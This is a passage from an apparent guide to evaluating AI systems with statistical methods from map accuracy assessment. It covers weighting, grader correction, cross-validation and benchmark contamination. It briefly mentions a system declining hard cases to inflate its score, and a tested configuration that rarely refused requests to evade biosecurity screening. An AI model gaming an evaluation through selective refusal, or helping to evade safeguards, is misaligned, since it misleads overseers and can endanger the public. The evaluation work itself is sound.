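Evaluators often want to reuse the same cases to test a new version of a system. They can, as long as each case keeps the weight it had when it was drawn. Stehman and Foody describe the same problem with maps, where someone takes a sample stratified by one map and later uses it to test another map on which some pixels have changed class.

Suppose the company's new version would escalate 150 of the 200 reports that the old version marked, and that the panel had upheld 130 of those. It would also escalate 6 of the 200 that the old version left unmarked, including 5 of the 8 misses. The 130 still represent 2.5 reports each and the 5 represent 47.5 each, so the new version finds about 562 of the 730 reports that deserve escalation, a producer's accuracy of 77%. An evaluator who treated the new version's own marks as the strata would weight the rows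 wrongly, and one who used no weights would get 91%.

The usual formulas for stratified samples no longer apply, because each row now mixes cases with different weights. Tyukavina and colleagues' protocol points to general formulas that sum the weighted cases directly instead of working from the cells of a matrix.

### Refusals and "don't know"

An AI system may refuse some cases, say that it doesn't know, or stop because of a technical fault. Leaving these unanswered cases out of the matrix usually inflates the system's score, because it is likely to decline the hardest ones. A developer could then raise the score by making the system decline more often.

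The evaluator can keep them in by giving unanswered cases a row of their own. She should also make them a separate stratum, since a simple random sample may include very few. Suppose another system reads the same 10,000 reports and declines to decide on 600:

| Number of reports | Deserved escalation | Did not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System marked the report | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| System left it unmarked | 190 | 8,810 | 9,000 |
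| System gave no answer | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Total | 730 | 9,270 | 10,000 |

How good this system is depends on what the company does with the 600:

| Treatment of unanswered reports | Overall accuracy | Producer's accuracy, deserved escalation |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leaves them out | 96.9% | 61% |
| The company files them unread | 94.7% | 41% |
| An officer reads them all and judges them correctly | 97.1% | 74% |

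The first line doesn't describe any way of running the system, because the company has to do something with the 600 reports. The third line gives the result for the system and an officer together, and requires the officer to read 600 reports a year. The evaluator should choose the line that matches how the company will work, and state that the system answered 94% of cases. Counting refusals, "don't know" answers and technical faults separately also helps, since they have different remedies.

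If the test includes requests that the system should refuse, such as a request for help with a crime, "refuse" needs a column as well as a row. User's accuracy for that class is then the share of refusals that were justified, and producer's accuracy is the share of harmful requests that the system refused.

The panel may also be unable to decide. Map-makers have the same problem when cloud hides a sampled place, and Olofsson and colleagues ask them to report the proportion of the sample affected. If a report is too vague for any officer to judge, "don't know" may be the best answer the system can give. These reports need a separate column in the matrix, or the evaluator will count a sensible "don't know" as a failure.

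### Kappa and F1

Many evaluators would rather report a single number than a matrix. Kappa and the F1 score are two popular choices, and map-makers have argued about kappa for decades.

Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. The company's system marks 5% of reports, and 7.3% deserve escalation. If the system had picked its 5% at random, it would still have agreed with the panel on 0.05 × 0.073 + 0.95 × 0.927, or 88.4% of reports. Kappa is the actual improvement over chance, divided by the largest possible improvement:

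(0.947 − 0.884)/(1 − 0.884) = 0.54

Congalton recommended kappa in his 1991 review, and the textbook he later wrote with Kass Green helped keep it in use. He argued that overall accuracy uses only the diagonal of the matrix, while kappa also accounts for the errors through the row and column totals. Analysts could also use kappa to test whether two matrices differed significantly. Kappa does deal well with the blank map described at the start. Chance agreement for that map is 95%, the same as its overall accuracy, so its kappa is zero.

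Robert Pontius and Marco Millones answered in 2011 with an article that proclaimed "Death to Kappa". According to Stehman and Foody, Pontius and Millones wrote that kappa has rarely if ever changed the conclusion of an accuracy assessment. Foody argues in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* that chance agreement is irrelevant to accuracy and that kappa models it badly. If a ranger finds illegal clearing where the map showed it, the ranger has no reason to care whether the algorithm labelled the pixel correctly by luck. The chance calculation also assumes a map-maker who assigns classes at random in the same proportions as the real map, which nobody would do.

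Kappa is also hard to interpret. In a matrix with two classes and an overall accuracy of 95%, kappa can be anything from −0.03 to 0.90, depending on how common the classes are and how the errors divide between them. Supporters could argue that kappa should vary this way, since 95% is a poor result when one class covers 95% of the land. Kappa and producer's accuracy are both zero for the blank map, but a producer's accuracy of zero means specifically that the map found none of the change. A manager can't tell from the company's kappa of 0.54 whether the system raises too many false alarms or misses too many incidents.

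The critics have the better argument when evaluators use kappa to score maps or AI systems against reference labels. Most of these objections are weaker when evaluators use it to measure agreement between two human graders, which is closer to its original purpose.

Pontius and Millones proposed dividing the errors into two parts instead. Quantity disagreement comes from giving a class too many or too few cases, and allocation disagreement comes from choosing the wrong ones. The company's system makes 530 errors. It marks 500 reports when it should mark 730, so 230 of the errors are quantity disagreement. The other 300 are allocation disagreement, made up of 150 false alarms and 150 misses that the system could have marked instead. Better choices could remove those 300 errors, but the system will miss at least 230 reports a year as long as it marks only 500.

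The F1 score combines user's accuracy *U* and producer's accuracy *P* for one class:

F1 = 2*UP*/(*U* + *P*)

The company's system has an F1 of 57%. An evaluator who forgot the weights would get 80%, so F1 is only as reliable as the matrix used to calculate it. Its advantage is that it ignores the 9,120 ordinary reports that the system correctly left unmarked, which inflate overall accuracy.

Tyukavina and colleagues point out that F1 weights false alarms and misses equally. Suppose a rival system has the two accuracies the other way round, with a user's accuracy of 48% and a producer's accuracy of 70%. Both systems have an F1 of 57%, so F1 can't help the company choose between them. The rival raises about 555 false alarms and misses 219 reports, while the company's system raises 150 and misses 380. The rival is the better choice if a miss does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a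 false alarm.

Stehman and Foody think a single figure of this kind is reasonable for comparing two interpreters, because neither is the reference and their order doesn't matter. When the figure is used to measure accuracy, they want the separate figures reported alongside it.

### Two decisions from one matrix

Tyukavina and colleagues' protocol describes two uses of a deforestation map that tolerate opposite kinds of error. Officials who use the map to send officers to stop illegal clearing need a conservative map with high user's accuracy, even if it misses much of the clearing, because every false alarm wastes a trip. An assessor who uses the map to decide where to sample wants it to include almost all the clearing, because clearing that the map leaves out makes her estimates unstable. False alarms do less harm here, since an interpreter will check the sampled places anyway.

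The company's managers also have two decisions to make using the same matrix. Suppose it costs $20 for an officer to read a report and $1,000 to investigate an incident, and each warranted investigation prevents $5,000 of losses on average.

One manager has to decide whether to investigate the reports that the system marks. Investigating all 500 would cost $500,000, and the 350 that deserve it would save $1.75 million, so the investigations are well worth the money. They would break even at a user's accuracy of 20%, far below the 63% at the bottom of the system's 95% interval. It would be better still to have an officer read the 500 first, which would cost $10,000 and remove most of the 150 false alarms.

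Another manager has to decide whether officers can stop reading the other 9,500, which would save $190,000 a year. But the company would then fail to investigate about 380 incidents. Each would cost it $4,000 (the $5,000 loss minus the price of the investigation), for a total of $1.52 million. Even at the low end of the 95% interval, with about 120 missed incidents, the company would lose about $480,000, which is more than it would save, so the officers should keep reading.

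So the system is good enough for the first decision, which depends on the top row of the matrix, but far from good enough for the second, which depends on the bottom row. The overall accuracy of 94.7% doesn't help either manager.

The managers could use the same matrix even if they disagreed about these costs. If each investigation prevented only $1,200 of losses, acting on the marked reports would no longer pay, because the break-even user's accuracy would rise to 83%. An evaluator who publishes the matrix lets readers redo this calculation with their own costs, which they usually know better than she does.

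An average cost can still mislead, since some misses are much worse than others. Stehman and Foody give an example from land cover. For someone studying how water moves through a landscape, confusing two kinds of forest matters less than confusing forest with buildings. They describe studies that weight each kind of error by its seriousness for a particular use. The company could do this by splitting the first column of its matrix into incidents that might kill someone and incidents that might only damage equipment. But with 8 misses in the sample, it would have too few of either kind for a useful estimate, and the possibility of a death may be enough to decide the question without a calculation.

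### The 85% target

Map-makers often compare the overall accuracy with a customary target of 85% instead of working out costs. The geographer James Anderson proposed this target in 1971. It became famous through *A Land Use and Land Cover Classification System* (Anderson, Hardy and colleagues, 1976), a scheme for sorting US land into standard classes.

Foody (2008), in *Harshness in image classification accuracy assessment*, went back to the original proposal for the 85% target. The 1976 publication mentions 85% only twice in 28 pages. The figure was a minimum specifically for mapping about nine broad classes, such as forest and water, at small scales. The pixels were 80 metres across, and the smallest patch on a typical map would have covered more than 200 of them. The target also applied to the individual categories, whose accuracies were supposed to be about equal, so Foody thinks it was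 closer to producer's accuracy than to overall accuracy. Anderson chose 85% because it was comparable to the accuracy people had achieved interpreting aerial photographs for the US Census of Agriculture.

Other map-makers adopted the target without its conditions. Foody found it had been used for a global map with 17 classes and pixels a kilometre wide, and for detailed maps of tree species in small areas. More detailed classes are generally harder to map. In part of one US national land-cover dataset, accuracy fell by 21% between the broad classes and the next level of detail. A target that was reasonable for nine classes can therefore be unrealistically high for thirty. It may also be too low for a few classes that look very different from each other. The 1976 scheme came with a warning that there is "no one ideal classification" of land, because each has to suit its users.

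A map with an overall accuracy far below 85% can still be accurate enough for its purpose. Foody describes ecologists who wanted to know whether ash and sycamore trees grow in clusters. They could tolerate a map that missed half the trees of each species, as long as no more than 5% of the ash and sycamore trees it showed were wrong. The wood contained many other species they were not studying, so a map with an overall accuracy of about 10% could have been enough.

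Foody wants map-makers to be stricter about margins of error. His example is one of his own studies, in which he and his colleagues accepted a map because its estimated accuracy was 89.5%. The 98% confidence interval ran from 84.7% to 94.2%, so at that level of confidence they couldn't rule out that the map was below the 85% target. The US Geological Survey (USGS) had applied the stricter test as early as 1980, when it compared the lower confidence limit for each category with 85%. Only residential land failed. The map showed nearly all of the sampled residential land correctly, but it also showed some other land as residential, which a single overall accuracy figure could have hidden.

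Fixed pass marks for AI systems can fail in the same ways. If the company required an overall accuracy of 85%, its system would pass easily, but a system that never escalated anything would also pass, with 92.7%. Whenever fewer than 15% of cases belong to the class that matters, a system can pass an 85% mark without finding any of them.

The same mark would be too harsh for some other judgements. Even the human programmers in METR's study, with their 68% acceptance rate, would have missed it. For tasks like this, Anderson's reasoning is more useful than his number. He asked how well people already did the job with the existing method. The company could likewise measure how many deserving reports a single officer catches in an ordinary week, using the panel's verdicts as the reference.

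Setting a target in advance is still useful because, as Foody notes, it makes it harder for people to decide after seeing the result that it was what they wanted all along. But Stehman and Foody want map-makers to choose both the accuracy measure and the target to suit the application, and the company can base its targets on its costs. Investigating marked reports is worthwhile only if user's accuracy is above 20%, and leaving the others unread is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.5% of them deserve escalation. At 0.5%, the average loss per unread report equals the $20 saved by not reading it.

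If the company had written down the second target, it would also have seen that its sample was too small to show that the target was met. Even if none of 200 unmarked reports had deserved escalation, the rate could still have been above 0.5%. To be 95% confident that it was below 0.5%, the officers would have to read about 600 randomly chosen unmarked reports and find none that deserved escalation.

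## Estimating how often something happens when the grader makes mistakes

Many AI reports state a rate rather than an accuracy, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are unsound or the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule. The developer usually runs an automatic grader over thousands of outputs and reports the percentage it flags. Any grader misses some unsound answers and flags some sound ones, so the reported rate is right only if the grader makes equal numbers of both mistakes.

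### Counting pixels

Map-makers have the same problem when they use a map to measure area. Counting the pixels mapped as forest loss and multiplying by the size of a pixel gives a biased estimate of how much forest a country has lost, because the map contains mistakes. Loss the map omits makes the total too small, and false alarms make it too large. Tyukavina and colleagues call this method pixel counting and consider it naive because of this bias.

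The size of the bias follows from the two accuracy figures for the class. The correctly mapped area equals the mapped area times user's accuracy, and it also equals the true area times producer's accuracy. Therefore:

mapped area / true area = producer's accuracy / user's accuracy

Counting pixels gives the right area only when producer's and user's accuracy are equal. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024) uses a US government crop map with a producer's accuracy of 94.2% and a user's accuracy of 97.2% for maize in Iowa, so counting its pixels should give about 3% too little maize. On the invented deforestation map from Olofsson and colleagues, the accuracies are 75% and 88% respectively. That map shows deforestation on 2% of the region, while the reference labels give 2.35%, plus or minus 0.7 points. Real maps can be much further off.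 Lu and colleagues cite a study of the world's drylands in which people labelled sharp images by eye and estimated 40 to 47% more forest than earlier maps had shown.

Tyukavina and colleagues' protocol therefore estimates the area from the reference labels of a probability sample. The map only supplies the strata, which determine where the assessor samples and how much weight each label gets. The protocol advises against calling the result an "error-adjusted" area, as some authors do, because the term suggests that the estimate starts from the map's own total. An assessor could estimate the area without a map, from a simple random sample of places, though she would almost always need a larger sample. A bad map makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

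### The same method with a model grader

Suppose a model grader reads 10,000 answers from an AI system and flags 1,200 of them, or 12%, as unsound. Experts then recheck 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers, drawn at random, without knowing which are which:

| | Answers | Rechecked | Unsound, according to experts | Estimated unsound answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 900 |
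| Unflagged | 8,800 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 440 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 1,340 |

The stratified estimator used earlier for the incident reports gives the share of unsound answers:

0.12 × 0.75 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.090 + 0.044 = 13.4%

Its standard error is:

√( 0.12² × 0.75 × 0.25/199 + 0.88² × 0.05 × 0.95/199 ) = 1.4 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from 10.6% to 16.2%. The grader flagged about 300 sound answers and missed about 440 unsound ones, so its count is about 140 too low. Its 12% lies inside the interval, so the experts' sample doesn't prove the count wrong. But a developer who treated the grader as infallible would report 12% with a margin of 0.6 points, which excludes the best estimate.

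As with the incident reports, most of the uncertainty (about 93% of the variance) comes from the unflagged answers. One more unsound answer in the unflagged sample would raise the estimate by 0.44 points, compared with 0.06 points for one more in the flagged sample. If the experts read another 200 answers, the margin would fall from 2.8 points to 2.0 if those answers were unflagged, but only to 2.7 if they were flagged.

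If an evaluator here rechecked only what the grader flagged, she would find the false alarms but none of the misses. Her estimate would fall from 12% to 9%, which is further from the true rate.

Splitting the large stratum, as Olofsson and colleagues did for maps, helps here too, and it is easy when the grader gives each answer a score. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged answers scored just below the threshold, and 320 of the 440 misses are among them. If the experts divide their 200 rechecks of unflagged answers equally between those 1,000 and the other 7,800, the margin of error falls from 2.8 points to 2.2 without adding any rechecks.

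The developer could also move the grader's threshold until it flags 13.4% of answers. Map-makers have done something similar for forest loss in Indonesia and soybeans in South America, by choosing the version of a map whose pixel count matches the estimate from the sample. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that the errors remain and only balance over the whole area. A grader tuned this way could still give the wrong rate for medical answers alone, or for the next version of the system.

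As with the incident reports, these calculations treat the experts as correct. If they called 2% of the sound unflagged answers unsound, the estimate would rise by 1.7 percentage points.

### Correcting with the grader's error rates

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published another method, which estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the producer's accuracies of the two classes, which are called sensitivity and specificity in medicine. Sensitivity *S* is the share of unsound answers that the grader flags, and specificity *C* is the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged.

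If *θ* is the true share of unsound answers, the share *f* that the grader flags consists of correct flags and false alarms:

*f* = *θS* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *C*)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

*θ* = (*f* + *C* − 1)/(*S* + *C* − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 900/1,340, or 67.2%, and specificity is 8,360/8,660, or 96.5%. The estimate is then 0.0854/0.6370, or 13.4% again. The two results have to agree because both calculations use the same weighted error matrix, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

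The weights matter here too. The raw counts would give a sensitivity of 150/160, or 94%, and a specificity of 190/240, or 79%. With those figures, the formula gives an impossible rate of −12%.

The first equation also shows why the two kinds of mistake rarely cancel. Misses increase with the number of unsound answers and false alarms with the number of sound ones, so they balance at only one true rate, which is 9.5% for this grader. The grader undercounts unsound answers above that rate and overcounts them below it, so changes look smaller than they are. If an update halved the true rate from 13.4% to 6.7%, the share of answers the grader flags would fall from 12% to 7.7%, and the developer would report a drop of just over a third.

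Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula for model-graded evaluations. They simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels. The 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the grader's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' replies. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials for each of six models, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

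### Error rates from a different set of cases

The Rogan–Gladen formula is attractive because a developer could measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every new system. This works only if those two rates stay the same and just the share of unsound answers changes. If the next system gives unsound answers 30% of the time, for example, the grader will flag 22.6% of the answers, and the formula will correctly give 30%. An evaluator who instead reused the earlier finding that 75% of flagged and 5% of unflagged answers are unsound would get 20.8%, because those shares depend on how common unsound answers are. Lee and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods in simulations.

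The formula fails if the grader behaves differently on the new cases. An error *e* in the assumed specificity changes the estimate by:

*e*(1 − *θ*)/(*J* + *e*)

Here *J* is *S* + *C* − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags answers at random, so the worse the grader, the more the formula magnifies the error. In the example, *J* is 0.64. If the developer had measured specificity on easier answers and found 99% instead of 96.5%, the formula would give 16.6% unsound answers. On harder answers, the developer might have found 93%, which would give 8.3%.

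Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which correcting for grader errors made a wrong result worse. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so he knew each model's true accuracy. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points (95% interval: 19 to 49).

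This happened because the grader could barely tell Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones. Its *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model before sharing a correction between them. This requires human labels for every model, so sharing saves much less labeling. Finding similar values of *J* also doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the grader's *J* did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

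### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientists who have cheap predictions of something that is expensive to measure, such as the structure of a protein. To estimate a rate, the evaluator starts with the grader's rate over all the answers and adds a correction from a random sample that experts have also labelled:

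estimate = grader's rate overall + (experts' rate − grader's rate) in the sample

In the example, the unsound answers that the grader missed were 4.4% of all answers, and its false alarms were 3.0%. The correction is the difference, 1.4 points, which again gives an estimate of 13.4%. Because the experts' sample was stratified, the two rates in brackets need the usual weights. The method doesn't require any assumption about how accurate the grader is, but a more accurate grader gives a narrower interval.

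A later version, PPI++, adjusts how far the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + *λ* × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 ignores the grader. The evaluator chooses the *λ* that gives the estimate the smallest variance. When there are two classes and the grader has run on every answer, this *λ* is the share of flagged answers that are unsound minus the share of unflagged answers that are unsound, which here is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70.

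Survey statisticians have used both formulas for decades. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that the original formula is identical to the difference estimator from 1976, and that PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator found in survey textbooks. She criticizes the new literature for not fully acknowledging this, although Angelopoulos and colleagues did name the difference estimator. Their main addition was to extend the idea from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

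Map-makers use the same family of estimators. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a study that reduced the standard error for tree cover loss in Peru from 9.1% to 5.1% by combining labels for sample blocks with a coarser map of the whole area. With only two classes, PPI++ amounts to the poststratification described in the previous section.

In one of the first demonstrations of prediction-powered inference, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite predictions and 1,596 trusted labels for parcels of land. A confidence interval based on the predictions alone did not contain the true figure. Combining the predictions with labels, they needed 21 labels to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 when they used labels alone.

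The method's guarantee depends on the sample coming from the answers that the report covers. Mozer warns about using one pooled correction for different groups. Suppose the grader's rate is 1 percentage point too low for system A and 5 points too low for system B, and an evaluator adds the same average correction to both. The correction cancels when she subtracts one rate from the other, so the difference between the systems is still off by 4 points, however many labels she collects. She needs a separate correction for each system, and a new one if the grader's provider updates the model halfway through, which Mozer says can happen without notice.

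In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the only method that put Gemma ahead. But it estimated a lead of 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell just outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler thinks evaluators should doubt every method when the grader is this poor.

### When the correction isn't worth it

An evaluator who has 400 expert labels from a simple random sample could report the experts' rate and ignore the grader. For the invented case, the alternatives compare as follows:

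| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 3.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the sample | 3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points |
| PPI++ or poststratification | 2.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the estimate from the labels alone. It no longer matches the stratified result because the evaluator hasn't weighted the sample to match the known share of flagged answers, 12%, so a sample with too many flagged answers distorts her estimates of the grader's error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula. There is little reason to use the Rogan–Gladen formula when the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones in the report. It is mainly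 useful when the labels come from a different set of answers, and then the evaluator has to argue that the grader behaves the same way on both sets.

Lee and colleagues worked out how good a grader must be for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% when half the answers are unsound. By the same condition, both must be above 91% when 13.4% of answers are unsound, and above 96% when 5% are. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Newer models may be good enough on both.

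Prediction-powered inference can also give a less precise estimate than the experts' labels alone. According to Lu and colleagues, it helps only when the differences between the grader's labels and the experts' vary less than the experts' labels do. The grader in the example meets this condition at a true rate of 13.4%. At 5% it narrowly fails, because almost half of its flags would be false alarms, and correcting for its mistakes adds more noise than the grader removes. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader less weight.

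Sometimes the raw count is closer to the truth than a corrected one. In the example, the grader's 12% is off by an estimated 1.4 points, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the correction doesn't reduce the typical error. If the experts had rechecked only 25 flagged and 25 unflagged answers, the standard error would have been 4.1 points, and the correction would usually have made the estimate worse. Fiedler cites a 2003 study in veterinary epidemiology that found the same for disease tests.

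But the evaluator can't know that the raw count is close to the true one without a good sample of labels. If she has only a few, she can report that "the grader flagged 12% of answers" and give the wide interval for the true rate alongside. She shouldn't write that 12% of answers are unsound.

Rare events such as rule-breaking need particular care. Suppose the grader flags 20 of 10,000 transcripts, and experts confirm all 20 and find no violations in a sample of 200 of the others. The stratified formula then gives a rate of 0.2% with a standard error of zero. But finding no misses in the sample doesn't rule out misses in the remaining transcripts, as explained earlier, and the grader may have missed almost 150 cases.

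## Stating where and when a result holds, and comparing systems

A weighted error matrix or a corrected rate describes the cases the evaluator sampled from and the system that handled them. Readers often want to apply it to something else, such as one country, one language, next year's cases or the latest version of the system. Next, the evaluator states which of these uses the evidence supports.

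### Regions and subgroups

Tyukavina and colleagues urge caution in using a map for a single country when it has been validated only globally. Accuracy varies from place to place, because some regions have more cloud or a more complicated landscape, and the global figure can be high even when accuracy in one region is poor. Suppose a map is 90% accurate worldwide, and one country covers 1% of the land. If accuracy there fell from 90% to 60%, the global figure would drop by only 0.3 points. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, consider a single global number "of little value" for judging a particular region.

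The remedy is to assess the region separately. The assessor starts with the places from the global sample that lie inside it, then adds more until the estimate is precise enough. A global sample of 1,000 places would include only about 10 in this country. If she expects an accuracy of 60% and wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points, she needs about 370.

The company has the same problem if some of its sites write their reports in Spanish. Suppose these make up 10% of the unmarked reports, so about 20 of the 200 in the sample are in Spanish. Even if the officers found no missed incidents among those 20, the true rate of missed incidents among unmarked Spanish reports could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A manager at one of those sites can't rely on the company-wide figure and needs a larger sample of Spanish reports.

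The performance of general-purpose models also varies a lot between domains. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. An average of the two scores would not show how well the model does in either domain.

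Reporting results by difficulty lets readers estimate a system's accuracy on their own mix of cases. If a system is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, its overall accuracy is 88% for a user with 80% easy cases and 77.5% for a user with half of each. These estimates hold only if each user's easy and hard cases resemble the ones in the test.

Evaluators should choose the subgroups before they see the results. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so with 20 independent subgroups there is a 64% chance that at least one interval is wrong. If one subgroup looks surprisingly bad, the evaluator can test it again on new cases.

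### Testing the model and assessing the map

While building a map, the map-maker usually sets aside some of her labelled places, trains the algorithm on the rest and checks its predictions for the places she held back. In cross-validation, she divides the labelled places into several parts, called folds, and tests the algorithm on each fold after training it on the others.

Tyukavina and colleagues accept this as a test of the model, which helps the map-maker choose an algorithm and its settings, but not as an assessment of the map. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), which defends one form of the method, also calls the two aims "subtly but importantly distinct".

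Test accuracy and map accuracy differ because labelled places are rarely typical of the map. Meyer and Pebesma note that global ecological data come largely from Europe and North America, and from intensively studied areas within them. Places held back from such data lie in the same areas, so testing on them doesn't measure how the map performs elsewhere. A map-maker who tries many settings and reports the best test score will also overstate the map's accuracy, because that score is partly luck. Sialelli and colleagues warn that neighbouring satellite image tiles overlap, so a split by tile can put the same ground in both the training and test sets.

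Similarly, an AI product may include instructions, tools and safety filters as well as a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several configurations of one OpenAI model, which differed only in their safeguards. The testers asked for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early configuration without the separate safety filters rarely refused, while every configuration with full safeguards refused. The first result is useful to engineers who want to know what happens if the filters fail, but would mislead someone who wanted to know how the released product behaves.

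### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Map-makers often have no probability sample, and they disagree about what to do instead. The disagreement is over how to treat nearby places, which tend to be alike. If the test places are next to the training places, a model can do well on the test without learning anything that holds further away.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained a model to predict forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, from satellite and environmental data. Their reference data came from 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They first assigned places to folds at random, then grouped neighbouring places into the same fold so that most test places were far from the training data. The table gives R², the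 share of the variation in biomass that the model explains, and the typical error as a percentage of the average:

| Test | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 19% |
| Spatial folds | 0.14 | 26% |
| Guessing the average everywhere | about 0 | 27.7% |

When the researchers removed all training data within 100 kilometres of a test place, their model explained almost none of the variation in biomass. A model given only each place's coordinates did about as well as theirs at every exclusion distance. The satellite and environmental data were enough to locate a place to within about 25 kilometres, so their model had probably learned where each place was and predicted biomass similar to that of its neighbours.

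Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial folds also give wrong estimates of a map's error. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They selected 500 training places evenly, at random or in clusters, and repeated each kind of selection 500 times. Random folds gave nearly the right error for evenly spread and random places, but underestimated it for clustered ones. Spatial folds overestimated the error in all three cases. A separate probability sample gave an unbiased estimate in all three, even though some of its places lay close to training places.

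A simple example shows why both criticisms can be right. Suppose a map is right at 90% of places near its training data and 60% of places far away. Random folds test it only on near places, and spatial folds only on far ones:

| Share of the map near training data | True accuracy | Random folds | Spatial folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.5% | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 66% | 90% | 60% |

Neither method accounts for how much of the map is near the training data, and the map's true accuracy depends on this. Ploton and colleagues were right that their model predicted poorly far from the forest plots, but as Wadoux and colleagues correctly argued, this doesn't measure the accuracy of a whole map. Both groups found that random folds overstate a map's accuracy when the training data are clustered.

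Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose a compromise. They measure how far the map's pixels are from the nearest training data, then choose folds in which the test places are at similar distances from the data used for training. When they repeated the Amazon simulation, this method gave a reliable estimate for random, patchy and clustered training data. The estimate was still too optimistic when they applied the model to a new region, because the training data contained nothing like it. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

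The same choice arises if the developer tuned the company's AI system on reports from three sites. The developer can estimate how it will do at those sites by testing it on reports held back at random from them. To estimate how it would do at a new site, the developer can tune it on two sites, test it on the third, and repeat until each site has been the test site. Only the officers' random sample shows how the system does across the whole company.

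### Marking where a model can be applied

A model will make a prediction for any pixel, even one unlike its training data. Meyer and Pebesma therefore want map-makers to grey out the places where nobody can assess the predictions. Their method compares each pixel's rainfall, elevation and other inputs with those in the training data. If the difference is greater than any found in cross-validation, the pixel lies outside what they call the area of applicability.

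Marking unreliable areas also protects people who build on the map. Meyer and Pebesma describe global soil maps that used other modelled maps as inputs and later became inputs to new maps. Nobody had marked the unreliable areas, so the later map-makers treated the predictions as true values.

The method can't detect differences that the inputs don't record. Two forests may have the same rainfall and elevation but very different logging histories. If the inputs don't include logging, the method will treat the second forest as similar to the training data even though its biomass is different.

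The company could apply the same idea by sending an officer any report in a new language or about unfamiliar equipment. This is harder with a general-purpose model. A map-maker has the same measurements for every pixel, so she can calculate how different two pixels are, but there is no agreed way to measure how different a legal question is from a programming task. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data either. The evaluator can generally only list the kinds of case she tested and state that the result doesn't cover others.

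### Answers seen in training

A benchmark score is too high if the model saw some of the answers during training, an error known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's items but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. It will get all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%.

Map-makers can keep test places out of the training data because they choose both. An AI evaluator often has no control over the training data or the test items, and copies of a public benchmark may appear on many websites. She can check for contamination by comparing the model's score on old items with its score on new ones written after its training ended. If the model scores 68% on 500 old items and 60% on 500 new ones, the difference is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6. This suggests contamination only if the new items are no harder than the old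 ones.

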